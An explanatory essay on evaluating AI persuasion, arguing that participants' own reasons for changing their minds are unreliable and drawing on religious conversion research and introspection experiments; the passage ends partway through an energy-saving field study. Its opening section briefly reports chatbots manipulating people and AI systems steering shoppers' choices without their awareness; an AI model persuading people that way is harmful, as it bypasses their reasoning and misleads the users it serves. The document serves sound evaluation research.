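# Measuring AI persuasion when people misreport why they changed their minds

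## What has to be measured, and why asking people is not enough

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system, usually a chatbot, to change what people believe or do. Researchers study it mostly through experiments in which people talk with a chatbot that argues for a position, and the researchers check whether those people's views change. The field has grown as chatbots have become more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has alone run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants, according to its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026).

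Evaluators usually want to know how an AI system changes people's minds, as well as whether it does. Persuading someone with good evidence is quite different from producing the same change through flattery or a false deadline. Asking people what happened is not a reliable way to tell the two apart. They can generally give sincere reasons for changing their minds, but those reasons are often not what moved them, a pattern familiar from religious converts' stories and experiments on introspection.

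Here, persuasion means any attempt through communication to change what someone believes or does. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning, often by hiding its purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which has open goals and offers facts and reasons that the listener can scrutinise. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, instead limits "persuasion" to giving reasons and excludes manipulation from it. Undue influence is influence that is improper under a stated standard because of the relationship, the means used or the result. One such standard, in FindLaw's text of the *California Code, Welfare and Institutions Code*, is "excessive persuasion" that overcomes a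 person's free will and results in inequity.

Whether persuasion is fair doesn't depend on how much it changes people's minds. A chatbot can change them a lot through fair argument, or try unfair methods and persuade nobody. Akbulut and colleagues still count the failed attempt as a harm.

### An invented test

Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving on its busiest roads, and an evaluator wants to know how a chatbot could change people's opinions of the plan. (This example and all its figures are invented.) The evaluator recruits 2,000 people and asks them to rate their support for the plan from 0 to 100. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for road pricing. The other half talk with the same chatbot about cooking. Afterwards, everyone rates the plan again.

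| Invented figures | People | Mean support before | Mean support after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about road pricing | 1,000 | 50 | 63 | +13 |
| Talked about cooking | 1,000 | 50 | 52 | +2 |

The evaluator also asks the people whose views changed after the road-pricing chat why they changed. Of these people, 70% say the facts convinced them and 5% mention the chatbot's manner.

Real experiments look much like this. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had people rate a conspiracy theory they believed on a 0–100 scale before and after a chat with an AI. For some participants, the chat was about an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs. One of the two experiments also asked participants to explain why the AI had or had not persuaded them. The size of the shift is plausible too, since Simon describes a British experiment with more than 42,000 participants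 in which views moved about 10 points.

Reading the invented result as good news relies entirely on the least reliable data the evaluator collected. On that reading, the chatbot persuaded people fairly, because the facts accounted for most of the change in their views and its manner for hardly any.

### Belief, change and cause

A person in this test can report three things. A report of belief is what they say they think now, such as "63 out of 100". A report of change is what they say about whether and how far their view moved, such as "I've come round to it a bit". A report of cause is what they say moved it, such as "It was the congestion figures". Each report requires the person to know more than the one before, including more that they can't observe in themselves.

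The first thing to measure is belief. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they are attending to at the time, but that their reports go wrong when a researcher asks about something they never attended to, because they then have to infer the answer. Someone rating a road-pricing plan may lie, or may have no settled view and make one up on the spot. Two people with the same view may also give different ratings, such as 60 and 75. Still, the question is about the present, and the person answering has something in front of them to consult.

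People find it hard to report changes in their own attitudes. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, point out that to answer a question such as "did this make you more or less supportive?", respondents must work out what they think, work out what they would have thought otherwise, and compare the two. They can inspect only their present opinion. A participant who now stands at 63 has to guess where she would stand had she never had the chat. She may rely on her memory of what she thought before, but people tend to remember their old attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were, so someone who changed her mind can sincerely say she always thought so. Even if she remembered perfectly, her earlier view might not be the one she would hold now without the chat, since it could have drifted anyway.

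A report of cause involves all of that and also requires the person to divide the change among its possible sources. To know that the facts moved her, a participant would have to know what she would think if the chatbot had given her the same facts coldly, or had been just as warm but offered no facts. She had neither conversation. She may also not have noticed what influenced her. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports a shopping experiment in which AI systems steered people's choices largely without their awareness, and people cannot name an influence they did not notice. But they can nearly always find a plausible explanation among the things they remember, and "the facts convinced me" is both plausible and flattering.

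People's reports of why they changed their minds can still be correct. In the conspiracy experiments, participants' own accounts linked the larger drops in belief to factual argument, and the experimental comparison supported their accounts. Of all the changes that Costello and colleagues made to the conversation, only telling the AI to persuade without facts and arguments shrank the effect substantially. Those participants seem to have been broadly right, but the researchers needed the experiment to find that out.

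### Why two ratings beat one question about change

The 0–100 rating is a self-report as well, so it may seem odd to trust it where a report of change will not do. The difference is in who makes the comparison. The participant gives two reports of belief, some time apart, and the evaluator does the subtraction. If each rating is the person's real belief plus some error, then

measured change = real change + (error after − error before)

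and any error that stays the same drops out. Someone who always adds 5 points to look public-spirited adds them both times, and they vanish.

The statistician Lumley (2022) points out that when 30% of Americans tell a pollster there is solid evidence of widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it is hard to know how many believe it and how many are following a party line. It is more informative that the share was about the same a year earlier, because the same mixture of belief and loyalty probably produced both results. He thinks repeating a question picks up change much better than asking people whether their opinion has changed. This method depends on keeping the question and the setting fixed. Moving a poll from telephone to online between rounds, as happened with one he discusses, introduces a new error that may look like a change of mind.

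Other errors change between the two ratings even when the evaluator keeps everything fixed. People think a topic over after being asked about it, get tired, or get used to the scale. Subtracting each person's first rating from their second cannot remove these errors, but comparing the result with the change in a control group can.

### The control group and the treatment effect

Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the AI Security Institute's research, defines influence as getting a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Everything hangs on "otherwise". For each participant there are two possible second ratings, one following the road-pricing chat and one without it. In the notation that Graham and Coppock use, these are Y(1) and Y(0), and the effect on that person is

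Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody can ever observe both. A participant who has had the chat cannot also not have had it.

Random assignment gets round this for groups, though not for individuals. Had people picked their own topic, those already warming to road pricing might have chosen to talk about it, and their later support would have owed little to the chatbot. A random draw takes no notice of anyone's politics or whether they own a car. With 1,000 people on each side, the two groups will resemble each other closely, apart from small differences due to chance. The cooking group can therefore stand in for what the road-pricing group would have done without the argument. It is the control group: the randomly chosen people who do not receive the influence under test. The treatment effect is the average difference in outcome between the two groups, which for before-and-after ratings means

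treatment effect = mean change with the influence − mean change without it

In the invented test that comes to (63 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 13 − 2 = 11 points.

The 2-point rise in support for road pricing among people who talked about cooking need not have been caused by the conversation. Perhaps there was a news story that day, or people softened when they saw the question a second time. The evaluator does not have to find out, because the same influences acted on both groups and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes them. In a study that admits only people with strong views, scores are also likely to shift because of regression to the mean. Some participants will have scored unusually high on the day, and on average they will score a little lower next time whatever happens in between. Costello and colleagues analysed only people at or above the midpoint of the scale, and they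 included unrelated chats to rule this out as an explanation.

The choice of control also determines what the measured effect means. Using the cooking chat as the control removes any effect of spending time with an agreeable chatbot, whatever the subject. Akbulut and colleagues instead had their control group read information cards selected to favour one side, so their comparison shows what a chatbot adds to one-sided reading. If the road-pricing evaluator had given the control group a leaflet in favour of the plan, a result of 11 points would mean that the chatbot shifted opinion 11 points more than the leaflet did.

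The 11-point figure is an average, so it cannot show whether the chatbot moved any particular person. It would be the same if the chatbot had moved everyone by 11 points or had moved a fifth of them by 55 and the rest not at all. The figure also depends on people answering honestly. People who have just heard a chatbot argue for road pricing can guess what result the researcher is looking for, and some will give a higher number to oblige. The cooking group gets no such hint, so comparing the groups does not remove this error from the 11 points, and recruiting more people will not shrink it.

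### What an evaluator has to find out

An evaluation of a persuasive chatbot has four questions to answer:

1. How far did people move?
2. What moved them?
3. Was that influence undue?
4. Does it happen in ordinary use?

The 11 points are an answer to how far people moved, and the evaluator reached it without relying on anyone's report of change.

The 70% figure for facts and the 5% figure for manner are much weaker evidence of what changed people's minds than they look. If the facts persuaded people, most would credit the facts. But if the chatbot's friendly manner persuaded them, most might well credit the facts anyway, because they remember hearing some and because not many would think of, or care to admit, being won over by a pleasant tone. If both cases would produce roughly the same 70%, an evaluator cannot use that figure to tell them apart. The 5% is the share of people who mentioned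 manner, not the share of the effect that manner produced. To separate the effects of facts and manner, the evaluator has to randomly assign people to a version of the conversation with facts or one without.

Even if participants always reported accurately what changed their minds, an evaluator would still have to decide whether the influence was undue. A participant persuaded by false congestion figures is right to say that the figures convinced her, but the chatbot has still misled her. A chatbot's warmth is not improper merely because it persuades people. The evaluator needs a standard for undue influence and needs to state it before the results come in, because someone who chooses the standard afterwards can usually find one that gives the verdict they prefer.

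The invented test also differs from ordinary use. Its 2,000 participants had a conversation on a subject the evaluator picked, whereas at home they would choose the subject and could close the window. Simon thinks it is hard to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already have. Kalla (2026) argues in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because chatbots cannot force users into an openly persuasive conversation. Gausen, on the other hand, notes that influence can build up over repeated conversations, which a single session cannot measure. The 11-point figure could therefore overstate or understate how much months of everyday chats would change support for road pricing.

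## What conversion research found about the reasons converts give

Sociologists of religion encountered unreliable explanations of belief change long before anyone tested a chatbot. Most research on conversion has relied on converts' own explanations. But some researchers watched people join, or compared converts with people who had not converted, and found those explanations unreliable. Many of these researchers then concluded that friendship had caused the conversions that converts attributed to doctrine. The evidence for that conclusion is much weaker than the evidence against the converts' explanations.

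### Watching people join

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a small group on the American West Coast whose members expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The paper disguises the group and everyone in it, but it was an early American branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church, whose followers were later known as the Moonies. A missionary had brought the doctrine from Korea in 1959. Lofland and Stark observed the group closely from early 1962 to mid-1963 and more loosely for another year. They also interviewed converts' families and workmates, and people who had shown an interest without joining. By mid-1963 they counted 21 converts and had full information on 15.

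From these cases they drew seven conditions, each of which they thought necessary. A convert must:

1. feel acute tension over a long period, for example from thwarted ambition or an unhappy marriage;
2. see problems in religious terms, rather than psychiatric or political ones;
3. be looking for a religion, having found the conventional churches inadequate;
4. meet the group at a turning point, such as a move, a business failure or the end of college;
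5. form an affective bond with a member, or have one already;
6. have few close ties outside the group, or ties that do not get in the way;
7. spend a great deal of time with members, daily or even hourly.

They argued that the first six lead a person to profess the belief, and that intensive contact then makes the person willing to move in with the group and hand over their wages.

An affective bond means liking, trust or attachment between a person and whoever is influencing them, and it is the condition that bears most on self-reports. People grew attached to members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or strange. Lester, a graduate student, had already turned his life over to Miss Lee when he told an observer that he had not entirely reconciled her teaching with his intellect. Belief also changed more slowly than attachment when a newly married student left the group. He had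 been growing close to Lester and Miss Lee, but he rushed in one night, in tears, to say he was finished. He had chosen his wife over the group, although he still thought its message was probably true, and his belief took months to fade. Lofland and Stark summed up final conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

Decades later, in *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark wrote that once people had joined and learned the doctrine, they stressed belief as the centre of their conversion. He says he and Lofland "knew better" because they had observed the same people before and during the change and had seen social ties come before belief.

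That is the right kind of evidence because it compares what people say with what someone else saw, but there is less of it than Stark's summary suggests. Miss Lee already had five fully committed converts by December 1960, more than a year before the fieldwork began, and the paper relies on those early members for its life histories. The order of events in their cases comes from what they and their acquaintances later recalled. Miss Lee's own account, that she felt spiritually at one with the Korean group before she could agree with its message, is also a later recollection, and it is hardly an embarrassing thing for a believer to say.

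The 1965 paper also gave doctrine a larger role than Stark's later account does. Every convert in it was already a religious seeker who believed that spirits intervene in the world and that everything exists for a purpose. The group offered these seekers a detailed version of what they already half believed, and friendship helped convert them, not the public at large. Stark accepts that doctrine matters in other ways. For instance, people who change religion tend to pick one close to the one they grew up in.

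### The tests of the model

The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* calls the Lofland-Stark model the most often cited in the history of conversion research, and says tests have exposed serious empirical problems in it. One of the most useful tests, *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model* (Snow and Phillips, 1980), applied it to Nichiren Shoshu of America, a Buddhist movement whose members chant to a sacred scroll. Snow had taken part in the movement for a year and a half, and he and Phillips also coded 504 testimonies from its newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail about how the person had joined and how they had seen the world before. Another, *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984), compared ten case studies by various researchers, including the original study behind the model. The groups studied ranged from Hare Krishna and the Mormons to a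 UFO cult.

| Condition | Nichiren Shoshu converts (Snow and Phillips) | Ten groups (Greil and Rudy) |
|---|---|---|
| Acute, lasting tension | 69% recalled "spiritual" problems such as lack of purpose | Most, by converts' own accounts |
| Religious view of problems | 22% | Nine, to some degree |
| Looking for a religion | 22% | Six |
| Turning point | 72% recalled an event that might count as one | Most, by converts' own accounts |
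| Affective bond with a member | 82% came through friends or relatives | Eight |
| Weak outside ties | Not needed; some outside ties grew stronger | Six |
| Intensive contact | Essential, from Snow's observation | All ten |

Both pairs of researchers kept intensive contact and affective bonds as general requirements for conversion and discarded most of the others. Greil and Rudy found that seeking a religion and losing outside ties mattered mainly in groups that the public stigmatised and that demanded a new way of life, such as the Unification Church. Nichiren Shoshu members, by contrast, could keep their jobs and flats, and the movement wanted them to keep their friends as possible recruits.

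Converts and researchers can mean different things by "turning point." Snow and Phillips counted divorces, lost jobs and the military draft as turning points. Converts mentioned such events fairly often but seldom called them that. One young woman dated hers to a convention where the movement's leader waved in her direction. She was already a devoted member by then, so this turning point can't have led her to join.

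### Stress among people who did not convert

Many people are unhappy and most of them presumably don't convert, so the 69% figure is weaker evidence than it first appears for the idea that unhappy people convert. Members recalled about three problems each from before they joined, but problems were also common among the general public. In a 1957 University of Michigan survey that Snow and Phillips cite, roughly 41% of American adults reported marital problems, 75% of those asked reported problems bringing up children, and 19% had at some time felt on the verge of a nervous breakdown.

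In 1977, Max Heirich compared Catholics who had become involved in Pentecostalism, a form of Christianity that seeks direct experience of the Holy Spirit, with a matched sample of people who had not. Many of the converts reported high levels of tension beforehand, but according to Greil and Rudy, this did not significantly distinguish them from the matched sample. Although the sample was not a control group in the strict sense, because people had not been randomly assigned to meet Pentecostals, it did not need to be for this purpose. The converts may well have been under stress, as they said, but the comparison undermines their claim that they converted because of it.

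Stress could still be necessary for conversion despite Heirich's result, since a condition can be both common and necessary, as oxygen is for a fire. Stress might make people receptive but lead to conversion only when they also happen to meet the right group. The result does mean that stress cannot explain why these people converted while others like them did not, which is what converts claim to explain when they name stress as the cause.

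Other comparisons did find a difference. Ullman (1979), in *Change of Mind or Heart?*, found that converts reported more stressful childhoods and adolescences than non-converts, and more absent fathers. In *The "Moonies"*, a psychiatric study of 237 Unification Church members, respondents scored below a matched group on well-being and reported significantly greater neurotic distress before conversion. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) found that people who had gone through a religious change described their earlier lives differently from people who had not, but did not find strong differences between converts and people whose religion had changed in other ways.

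These findings could mean that distress leads to conversion, or that converts have a reason other people lack to search their childhoods for it. Comparing converts with other people can't show which explanation is right if everyone is describing the past in retrospect. Researchers have to measure distress earlier. Greil and Rudy knew of only one study that had done so, in which the psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested people while they were attending a Unification Church workshop. The attendees scored lower on well-being than a matched group of non-members. Some of the distress that members of that church remember is therefore probably real, though this doesn't show how much it contributed to their joining.

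### Friends, strangers and those who declined

Friendship looks like a better explanation for conversion. Of the 330 usable testimonies, 58% came from people recruited by friends and 24% from people recruited by relatives. Among the fifteen most active members of Snow's local chanting group, strangers had recruited only two.

Those percentages leave out everybody who turned a friend down. If members mostly invite people they know, most recruits will be people they know, even if friendship doesn't make the invitation more persuasive. A researcher needs to compare how often people say yes to friends and to strangers.

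Stark and his colleague William Bainbridge published such figures in 1980, using records of Mormon missionaries' contacts. Stark recalls that calling at strangers' doors rarely led to conversion, while meetings that a Mormon friend or relative arranged and hosted did so quite often. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in a review of Stark's later history of early Christianity, gives the rates as 0.1% for a knock on the door and 50% for a first contact in the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

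Even a gap that large is not a treatment effect, because someone who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house has already shown more interest than someone who merely opened the door. The friend may also have waited for signs of interest before asking. If Stark and Bainbridge had been able to send missionaries to people's friends at random, the gap would probably have shrunk, though it is hard to believe that it would have vanished.

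Two cases fit poorly with the claim that conversion needs friendship. In the UFO cult, recruits almost never formed close ties with members before joining, and a study of Mormon recruits found that bonds did not matter much. Snow and Phillips answer that the UFO followers had not really converted, because they already held the metaphysical outlook that the group taught. Greil and Rudy say something similar about both groups. They may be right, but the claim becomes very hard to disprove if researchers can reclassify each exception as something other than conversion. The perfect score for intensive contact is also weaker evidence than it seems. It includes the UFO cult because the cult demanded great commitment, even though it did not encourage its members to interact much. It also includes the Mormon study, for which Greil and Rudy's own table records no evidence either way.

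If friendship does come first and raise the odds of conversion, it could do so in several ways. By Snow and Phillips's account, a bond carries information to the newcomer, makes the message more credible and adds pressure to consider it. A friend also stays around long enough to deal with objections. Lester said that Miss Lee "keeps answering more and more questions", and that he was closing the holes he had found in her doctrine. Perhaps he was fooling himself, and affection made his objections seem answered. Or perhaps affection kept him in the room and the answers persuaded him, in which case his report of cause was partly right. Friends also resemble each other, so a doctrine that suits one may suit the other for the same reasons. Researchers who watch people join can establish that the friendship came before the belief, but to separate these possibilities they would have to give some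 people friendship without the arguments and others the arguments without friendship.

### How a new belief changes the remembered past

Several Nichiren Shoshu converts said they had become aware of their troubles only after joining. One man had not thought he was burdened by any problems when he joined, and learned of them only once they were solved. Another had considered himself "pretty cool" and found out through chanting that his life had been "a dead thing". Snow and Phillips are using converts' memories of feeling fine to cast doubt on converts' memories, but their doubt is justified whether or not those memories are accurate. If the second man really had felt fine, he added the misery to his story later, and if he hadn't, he has forgotten how he felt.

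Snow took the idea further with another sociologist. Snow and Machalek (1983), in *The Convert as a Social Type*, describe biographical reconstruction, in which people retell their past in the light of the belief they now hold. Their account breaks down into steps:

1. The convert takes on a new framework for making sense of the world, which covers their own life as well.
2. Judged by that framework, their old understanding was a mistake. A couple who had believed they were happily married now saw barriers and illusions between them.
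3. They sort through the past again, dropping some episodes, giving others a new meaning and connecting things that had seemed unrelated.
4. They reassign the causes. Converts who used to blame their parents, their school or society now blamed themselves, as a movement that sought to change the world by changing individuals had taught them to.
5. Where the remembered past still does not fit, they exaggerate, and sometimes they insert events that never happened.

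Snow and Machalek insist that converts are sincere when they reinterpret their past to fit what they now believe. But when a sociologist asks what led to the conversion, the conversion has already shaped the answer, and interviewing more converts does not correct for this. Snow and Machalek also treat this way of talking about the past as part of what identifies a convert, so their work cannot show how common it is among everyone who changes religion.

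Groups also teach converts how to tell their stories. James Beckford, who studied Jehovah's Witnesses, argued in 1978 that members construct their conversion accounts to present their experience in an appealing and convincing way. The Witnesses he studied described a slow, measured recognition of the truth, with little drama, and gave the main role to their organisation, the Watchtower Society. McKinnon compares these accounts with those from other traditions in *The sociology of conversion narratives*. Muslims often speak of reverting to Islam, because they hold that everyone is born in submission to God. A group of neo-pagans said they had always been this way, though most had once been active in another religion.

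These differences do not prove that the stories are wrong, since becoming a Witness may really be slow. But the neo-pagans' account is hard to reconcile with their own histories, and members who tell their stories repeatedly at meetings give researchers a well-practiced version.

### When a theory has the shape of a story

McKinnon applies the same suspicion to the sociologists. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, he points out that any story needs some trouble to start it, and that many include a moment of recognition after which the ending seems to have been inevitable. Lofland and Stark's conditions, placed in order, read rather like such a story: a person suffers, searches, reaches a turning point and finds the group. A convert needs some initial trouble to tell this story, and one who didn't mention an early interest in religion would leave a gap, which the interviewer would probably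 ask about until the convert offered something. The stages may therefore be features of storytelling rather than of conversion.

McKinnon's argument concerns how the evidence came to look as it does, and he offers no new observations to test it. Troubled people do sometimes look for answers and find them, and a true account of such a case would follow the same pattern. His argument is strongest against tension, seeking and turning points, where researchers had little evidence except what converts told them. It is weaker against affective bonds, since observers watched some of those form, and McKinnon accepts that later research has largely confirmed that most converts know a member before they accept the message.

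But observers have theories of their own. Sociologists learn to look for social causes, and Stark admits that he had to "overcome my sociological training" before he could see how much belief shapes a religious group. In Bay City, as the paper calls the group's home, observers saw people make friends and later saw them believe. They inferred that the friendships helped cause the belief, much as the converts inferred their own reasons for converting, though the observers had the advantage of notes from the time.

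### What former members say

McKinnon thinks the account of someone who has left a religious group is neither more nor less true than a believer's, even though the leaver has no faith left to defend. People who leave tell the story from a new end point, so the events they once described as leading to the truth now have to lead to a mistake and an escape.

Two surveys support this. In 1981 Trudy Solomon reported on former members of the Unification Church, some of whom had been through deprogramming. In deprogramming, people hired by a family try to talk a member out of a group, sometimes while holding them against their will. Former members who had contact with the anti-cult movement relied more on brainwashing to explain why they had belonged. In 1986 James Lewis found much the same among former members of several controversial groups. Those who had left without that contact took a milder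 view of what had happened to them.

Nobody assigned deprogramming at random, so the people who went through it may have differed from the start. But they were unlikely to have been the unhappiest members, since many had not chosen to leave, so prior unhappiness probably doesn't explain the result. More plausibly, they too had learned a story, this time from the people who got them out. Chatbot evaluators can accidentally cause the same thing. Participants who have just learned that a chatbot was instructed to persuade them may explain their change of mind quite differently than they would have before they were told.

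### The brainwashing dispute

By the late 1970s, people were publicly arguing about how much converts' explanations were worth. Many parents, some psychiatrists and some former members believed that groups such as the Unification Church recruited by brainwashing, which meant breaking down a person's ability to choose. If so, a contented member's explanation would be worthless as evidence, because the same process would have produced both the belief and the explanation. Most sociologists who studied these groups disagreed with the brainwashing claim. Snow and Machalek quote a parent at a 1976 rally who thought you could tell by looking into a member's eyes, and they found little scientific basis for such signs. Snow and Phillips saw little if any evidence that most conversions of the period were involuntary or coerced.

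*The Making of a Moonie* (1984), by the British sociologist Eileen Barker, reported that about nine in ten of the people who attended the Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979 did not join, which counts heavily against the strong version of the charge. Most of those who did join left within a couple of years. In an earlier comparison that Greil and Rudy describe, Barker found that converts differed from attendees who did not convert on a number of cognitive and emotional measures. Galanter's joiners, similarly, had a stronger need for company and fewer outside ties than the people who went home. If the workshops had overpowered people, these differences should have mattered less.

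These results rule out a technique that works on nearly everyone, but they don't show whether the Church treated the remaining tenth fairly. A confidence trickster who fools one person in ten has still cheated that person, and a finding that lonelier people joined is what one would expect if recruiters exploited loneliness. The group in the 1965 study was manipulative regardless of how few people it won over, because it found recruits mainly by sending members to other people's religious gatherings posing as fellow seekers.

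The importance of friendship doesn't settle the dispute either. Lofland and Stark cite Edgar Schein's work on coercive persuasion among prisoners, which found that the strongest influence was a prisoner's identification with a cellmate who had already reformed. A bond with a believer seems to matter both in prison and outside it, so finding one doesn't show which kind of influence took place. The two sides were also partly arguing about different things, since joining rates measure how powerful the recruitment was and many of the critics' complaints were about whether it was proper.

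### What carries over to chatbots

The invented road-pricing test repeats a fault of the older conversion studies, because the evaluator asked for reasons only from people whose views had changed, 70% of whom credited the facts. Heirich's remedy would be to ask people in the same group whose views had not changed what they thought of the facts. If a similar share of them found the facts convincing, that cannot explain why some people changed their views and others did not.

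The lesson about timing also applies to AI persuasion. Ratings taken before the conversation serve the same purpose as Lofland and Stark's early field notes, and serve it better because they cover everyone. An evaluator who still wants people's own accounts can follow a suggestion from Greil and Rudy, who trusted converts' memories of events more than their memories of motives and feelings. A convert's statement that she met the group soon after moving to San Francisco is easier to believe, and to check, than her statement that she was in turmoil at the time. Similarly, if a participant reports that the chatbot quoted congestion figures, an evaluator can check the transcript to see whether it did, but not whether the figures persuaded her.

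An evaluator can also randomly assign people to a warm or a cool chatbot. The sociologists could not randomly assign friendships in Northwest Town (a pseudonym), where Miss Lee made her first American converts.

The rest of the analogy is weaker. Converts spent months among people who agreed with each other, and often lived with them. The road-pricing participants had one conversation with one speaker, then went back to friends who knew nothing about the conversation. A person whose support for a traffic charge rises by 11 points has not acquired a new way of understanding her life, and Snow and Machalek explicitly distinguish conversion from a casual change of opinion. She also has no group to teach her a testimony or hold meetings where she can practise it. The affective bond may be missing too, at least until someone has used the same chatbot for weeks.

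She therefore has much less reason than a convert to rewrite her past, and we should not assume that her account of why she changed her mind is as unreliable as a convert's, though Snow and Machalek hold that everyone revises their life story in a milder way as new experiences come along. Laboratory experiments on introspection are better evidence of how far people misreport the causes of a small change, minutes after it happened and with no new faith to protect.

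## Why people misreport what changed their minds

People can be wrong about why they made a choice within seconds of making it, even when the choice is trivial and they have no reason to lie. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have influenced them, nearly everyone said no.

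The shoppers were confabulating, which means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the choice or belief. People can also make other errors when they describe a change of mind, and some of these affect what they say about the change itself as well as its cause.

### Inferring a likely cause

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explaining a choice can't access the thinking that led to it. In their view, people instead look through the possible causes they remember for ones that seem likely to have had that effect. For example, someone choosing between stockings on a table would find the knit a more plausible reason for their preference than the stocking's position. If this is right, people should overlook influences that seem implausible and cite plausible causes that had no effect on them.

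Nisbett and Wilson found both errors. In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. Learning "ocean-moon", for example, was meant to make students think of "Tide" when the researchers asked them to name a detergent. The prompts doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned the word pairs as a reason for their answers, and instead said things like "My mother uses Tide".

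In another experiment, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said that it had increased the impact. Someone who remembers a chatbot's congestion figures could likewise say that they persuaded her, even if they had no effect.

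People can also reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with the same college teacher, who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and rigid and distrustful in the other. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the warm version rated them attractive, and most who saw the cold version rated them irritating. The students denied that their feelings about the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. In the same way, a chatbot's warmth might make its arguments seem better, and people might then say they liked the chatbot because it argued well.

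Nisbett also ran an experiment with Nancy Bellows to test whether people know more about the influences on their own judgements than an outsider could guess. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Other people, who had never seen the file, guessed how such details would influence their own judgements. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

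| Judgement of the applicant | Readers' reports compared with actual effects | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about intelligence, probably because everyone knows which details are supposed to bear on it. The outsiders, who had only a one-line description of each detail, did just as well. On the other three judgements, the readers were wrong in much the same way as the outsiders.

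Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation shows that someone observed the cause only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. An evaluator can apply this standard to the invented road-pricing test by describing the conversation to people who never had it and asking what would have changed their minds. If about 70% of them say the facts, the same share as among the participants, the participants' answers could still be correct, but they are no evidence that the participants knew more about their own minds than an outsider could guess.

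These experiments don't show how often people in everyday life are wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes, though they were no better than the participants at predicting which details would matter. They also acknowledge that some people may have denied an influence because admitting it would have sounded silly.

### Forgetting the earlier view

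People who don't realise their view has changed cannot say what changed it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1970 experiment in which Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell measured people's opinions and, a week later, had them write essays against those opinions. People tend to move towards a position they feel they chose to argue for, and these participants did. But when asked to recall their opinions from the week before, they said they had thought the same as they did now. People in the control group remembered their earlier opinions without difficulty.

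In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman got a more dramatic result with an argument that everyone could hear. They asked high school students for their opinions on 30 issues, including busing, which meant taking children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing, along with a fourth student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued persuasively for the other side. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it, and those who had opposed it became much less hostile to it.

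Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the researchers still had those answers and would check. Students in a control group remembered theirs accurately. But the students who had supported busing remembered opposing it, on average, and even more strongly than the students who really had opposed it. None of them said the discussion had changed their position, and most said it had broadened their awareness of the issues or supported what they already thought.

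Religious converts often have months and a community of believers to help them retell their pasts. These students did it after one discussion.

An evaluator who collects reasons only from people who say they changed their minds will therefore miss some of those who changed most. These people can still give reasons for supporting road pricing, but they will be explaining why they hold a view they think they have always held. The before-and-after ratings will include them.

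### Underrating other people's influence

People seem especially reluctant to believe that they do things because others do. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson discuss, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. Their participants always denied that the other people had influenced them, however the researchers asked. Some may have known about the influence but not admitted it, since few people would want to say that they ignored an apparent epileptic seizure because others did.

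In *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected*, Nolan, Schultz and colleagues (2008) surveyed 810 Californians by telephone about why they saved energy. Of four reasons, respondents rated protecting the environment as the most important and other people saving energy as the least. But the best predictor of how often they said they tried to save energy was how often they thought their neighbours tried, with a correlation of 0.45. The correlation for believing that saving energy protects the environment was 0.06. The survey can't show whether the belief about neighbours or the behaviour came first, because people who save energy may assume that their neighbours do too.

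Nolan and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in San Marcos, California. They randomly assigned 981 households to receive one of five kinds of message on their front doors, each encouraging the same energy-saving habits. One kind gave only the advice. The other four each added a reason: saving money, protecting the environment, benefiting society or joining the neighbours. One of the neighbour messages said that 77% of San Marcos residents often used fans instead of air conditioning. The researchers then read the electricity meters and asked residents how much the messages had motivated them.

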